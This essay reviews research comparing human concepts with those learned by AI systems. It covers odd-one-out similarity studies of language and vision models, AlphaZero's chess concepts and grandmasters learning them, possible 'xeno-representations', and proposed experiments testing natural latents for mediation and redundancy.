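In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements about the same objects from AI models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, a language-only model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The analysis produced 66 dimensions that people could interpret. Some were categories, such as "animal-related", and others were visual, such as "fine-grained pattern".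 Du and colleagues also found that the dimensions aligned strongly with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models with images agreed with people's choices more consistently than those without.

The match in brain areas is striking, but the models may have learned these dimensions from people's descriptions of the objects. The number of dimensions isn't very informative, because it depends partly on the method of analysis.

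People disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from these disagreements that even an ideal model could predict only about 68% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. The representations it derived from language models predicted fewer than the ideal model would.

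### Different weights on the same concepts

A single agreement score can also hide differences in why a model and a person make the same choice. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network's activations and analysed them the same way as the human choices. The method gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

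The two sets of similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55, so one accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other. The best-matching pairs of dimensions reached a correlation of 0.80, but the match declined steadily for the rest. Even dimensions that seemed to mean the same thing differed. The human "animal" dimension was high for animals of all kinds, while the network's version was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

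Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while the network relied more on appearance, such as colour, shape and texture. The difference grew when Mahner and colleagues looked at which dimensions drove individual choices, and the network often made the same choice as people for different reasons. They found a smaller visual bias in CLIP, a model that learns to link pictures with captions.

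An earlier study suggests that making vision models larger would not remove such differences. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well vision models matched people's judgements, whereas training data and objectives mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly.

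Natural latents depend on the choice of observables, so we would expect something like this. Photographs of different animals have a lot in common, but a crown and a throne are both royal mainly because of their social role, which may have little effect on the pixels.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Language models trained only on text matched people on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and motor properties. Visual training improved the match. So what a system can observe seems to affect which parts of a human concept it acquires, even if it uses the same word.

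Agreement between models and people can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variance in the distances inferred from people's choices. But when GPT-3 answered other kinds of question about the same objects, the similarities from one task explained less than half the variance in those from the others, whereas people's concepts stayed much the same across tasks. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so this result may not hold for them, but a high score on one task is not enough to show that a model has a stable concept.

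### Chess without human teachers

The models in these comparisons learned from photographs, labels or text that people had produced. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. The concepts emerged during training.

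The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and ours is some of the best evidence that a shared environment can produce shared concepts, because shared data can't explain it. Chess is a very small environment, though, with exact rules and the same goal for every player. The researchers also chose which human concepts to look for, so the result shows that AlphaZero has many of our concepts but not how many other concepts it has.

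In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) went looking for the others. Their method had four steps:

1. Collect positions in which a late version of AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker one prefer different moves.
2. Compare the sequence of moves AlphaZero plans to play with sequences it considered and rejected. Find a direction v in the network's activations, using as few neurons as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ throughout, where z⁺ comes from the chosen sequence and z⁻ from a rejected one. (If the plan works by avoiding something, reverse the inequality.)
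3. Train an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely finds the right moves, on positions that exemplify the direction. Keep the direction only if this student then does better on new examples.
4. Keep the direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it better than activations from human games.

The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% survived both.

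Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
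|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated games by AlphaZero. The players might have improved because they learned AlphaZero's general style, or because the later puzzles were easier. The experiment with student networks did include such a control, and the networks learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

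### Why a concept can be unfamiliar yet learnable

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left the black king weaker, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage.

Grandmasters already know every part of this plan, including provoked pawn moves, weak kings and queen sacrifices. The combination was new, as was the judgement that it applied in this position. The concept can therefore be a function of variables the player already has, even if the player has never had a reason to calculate it. Schut and colleagues compared this concept's direction with those of known concepts and found strong links to controlling space and recapturing pieces.

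They suggest several reasons why people might have missed such combinations. Players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which influence which moves they consider. Their opponents make mistakes, so a move that complicates the position can be a better practical choice than the best move. Players also get tired and have limited time, while AlphaZero has no incentive to win quickly. None of these differences prevents a person from understanding the result.

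The small number of examples fits the argument about toddlers and apples. Here, a grandmaster's knowledge of chess supplies the short list of candidates. The small number also fits Wentworth's answer to Soto that people could learn a system's unfamiliar concepts by paying attention to them.

Not every concept was learnable this way. For one that involved giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but rejected the corresponding idea in a later puzzle. Because the method selected teachable concepts, it can't be used to estimate what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The discarded directions may include concepts too hard for people, but they may also include many that apply to only one position.

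### Concepts with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the stronger possibility that language models use distinctions people have no adequate concept for. They use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but people can't adequately interpret.

They support the idea with a counting argument. A property of a network's internal state is a set of possible states, so a network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties. Even ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties, far more than anyone could describe briefly. If the state space is infinite, there are more properties than finite descriptions.

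This calculation shows very little about trained networks, as Pierucci and colleagues largely acknowledge. Most of those properties are arbitrary sets of states that the network never uses. The calculation also applies to a human brain, so it gives no reason to think that brains and networks use different properties. Whether any xeno-representations exist is an empirical question.

They argue more persuasively that researchers' methods would mostly find human concepts whether or not the model had others. Many methods start with a human concept, such as truthfulness, and test whether a model represents it. Even methods that start from the activations usually count a feature as a success when somebody can label it.

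Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that researchers can locate reliably, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that nobody can describe well. The last requirement is hard to test. Most of the features that Ognev and colleagues found have no clear description, but the automatic labelling may be poor, or the autoencoder may have split one concept into several features. Researchers could check by adapting the method of the grandmasters' puzzles, showing people examples of a stable feature and seeing whether they learn to predict when it is active. If they do, the concept is one that people can learn but had not named.

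If many independently trained models shared an unlabelled feature that people could not learn, this would be evidence that models converge, but it would count against the claim that the variables they share are human concepts.

### Has anyone tested mediation and redundancy?

A feature could be present in every language model and every person without being a natural latent. The studies of shared features and odd-one-out choices measure neither mediation nor redundancy.

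Wentworth announced his testing project in 2021, but the informal checks he had described by 2023 did not measure them either. In 2022 a reader of his essay on minimal latents proposed a more direct experiment, similar to the one Chan, Lang and Jenner later sketched for handwritten digits:

1. Choose a system whose latents scientists think they already know, such as a simulated magnet, and divide it into observables X₁, …, Xₙ.
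2. Train a network to output a variable Λ, with one penalty for any dependence that remains between the observables given Λ and another for the amount of information in Λ.
3. Compare Λ with the variables that scientists or other networks use for the same system.
4. Train another network to perform various tasks using only Λ, and see whether it does as well as a network trained on those tasks in the ordinary way.

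The reader expected ordinary networks to learn the same variables only if they had to perform several tasks, since a single task might require only some of the variables.

A simulated magnet would be a good first test because the correct answer is known. Distant regions share a direction if alignment is strong and share nothing if it is weak. If the network found something else, the experimenter would know that the training had gone wrong before applying the method to photographs.

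As described, the experiment tests only mediation. Its penalty on information favours the smallest mediator, but other networks may not have that variable, as in the example of the hidden bit behind a noisy copy. The experimenter should therefore also train networks to predict Λ from each observable alone, which would give an upper estimate of the redundancy error. The theory would then give a numerical prediction. Suppose Λ has a redundancy error of 0.02 bits and a variable in another network has a mediation error of 0.05 bits. If both networks have learned the same probabilities, knowing the other network's variable should leave at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09 bits of uncertainty about Λ.

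As of October 2026, no published study appears to make this comparison or to measure both errors for a variable inside a trained network.

Sparse autoencoders could provide candidates for such a test. One example is the feature "this text is in French", with the two halves of a long article as the observables. Either half is enough to identify the language, so the redundancy error is tiny. But the halves also share a subject, an author and names, so the language alone is a poor mediator. Adding features for these would improve mediation, but one half might not be enough to identify all of them.

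To estimate the mediation error, an experimenter could train one model to predict the second half from the features alone, and another to predict it from the features and the first half together. The estimate is the first model's average loss minus the second's, in bits. Its accuracy depends on how well both models predict. If the second model fails to learn a connection between the halves, the features will seem to explain more than they do.
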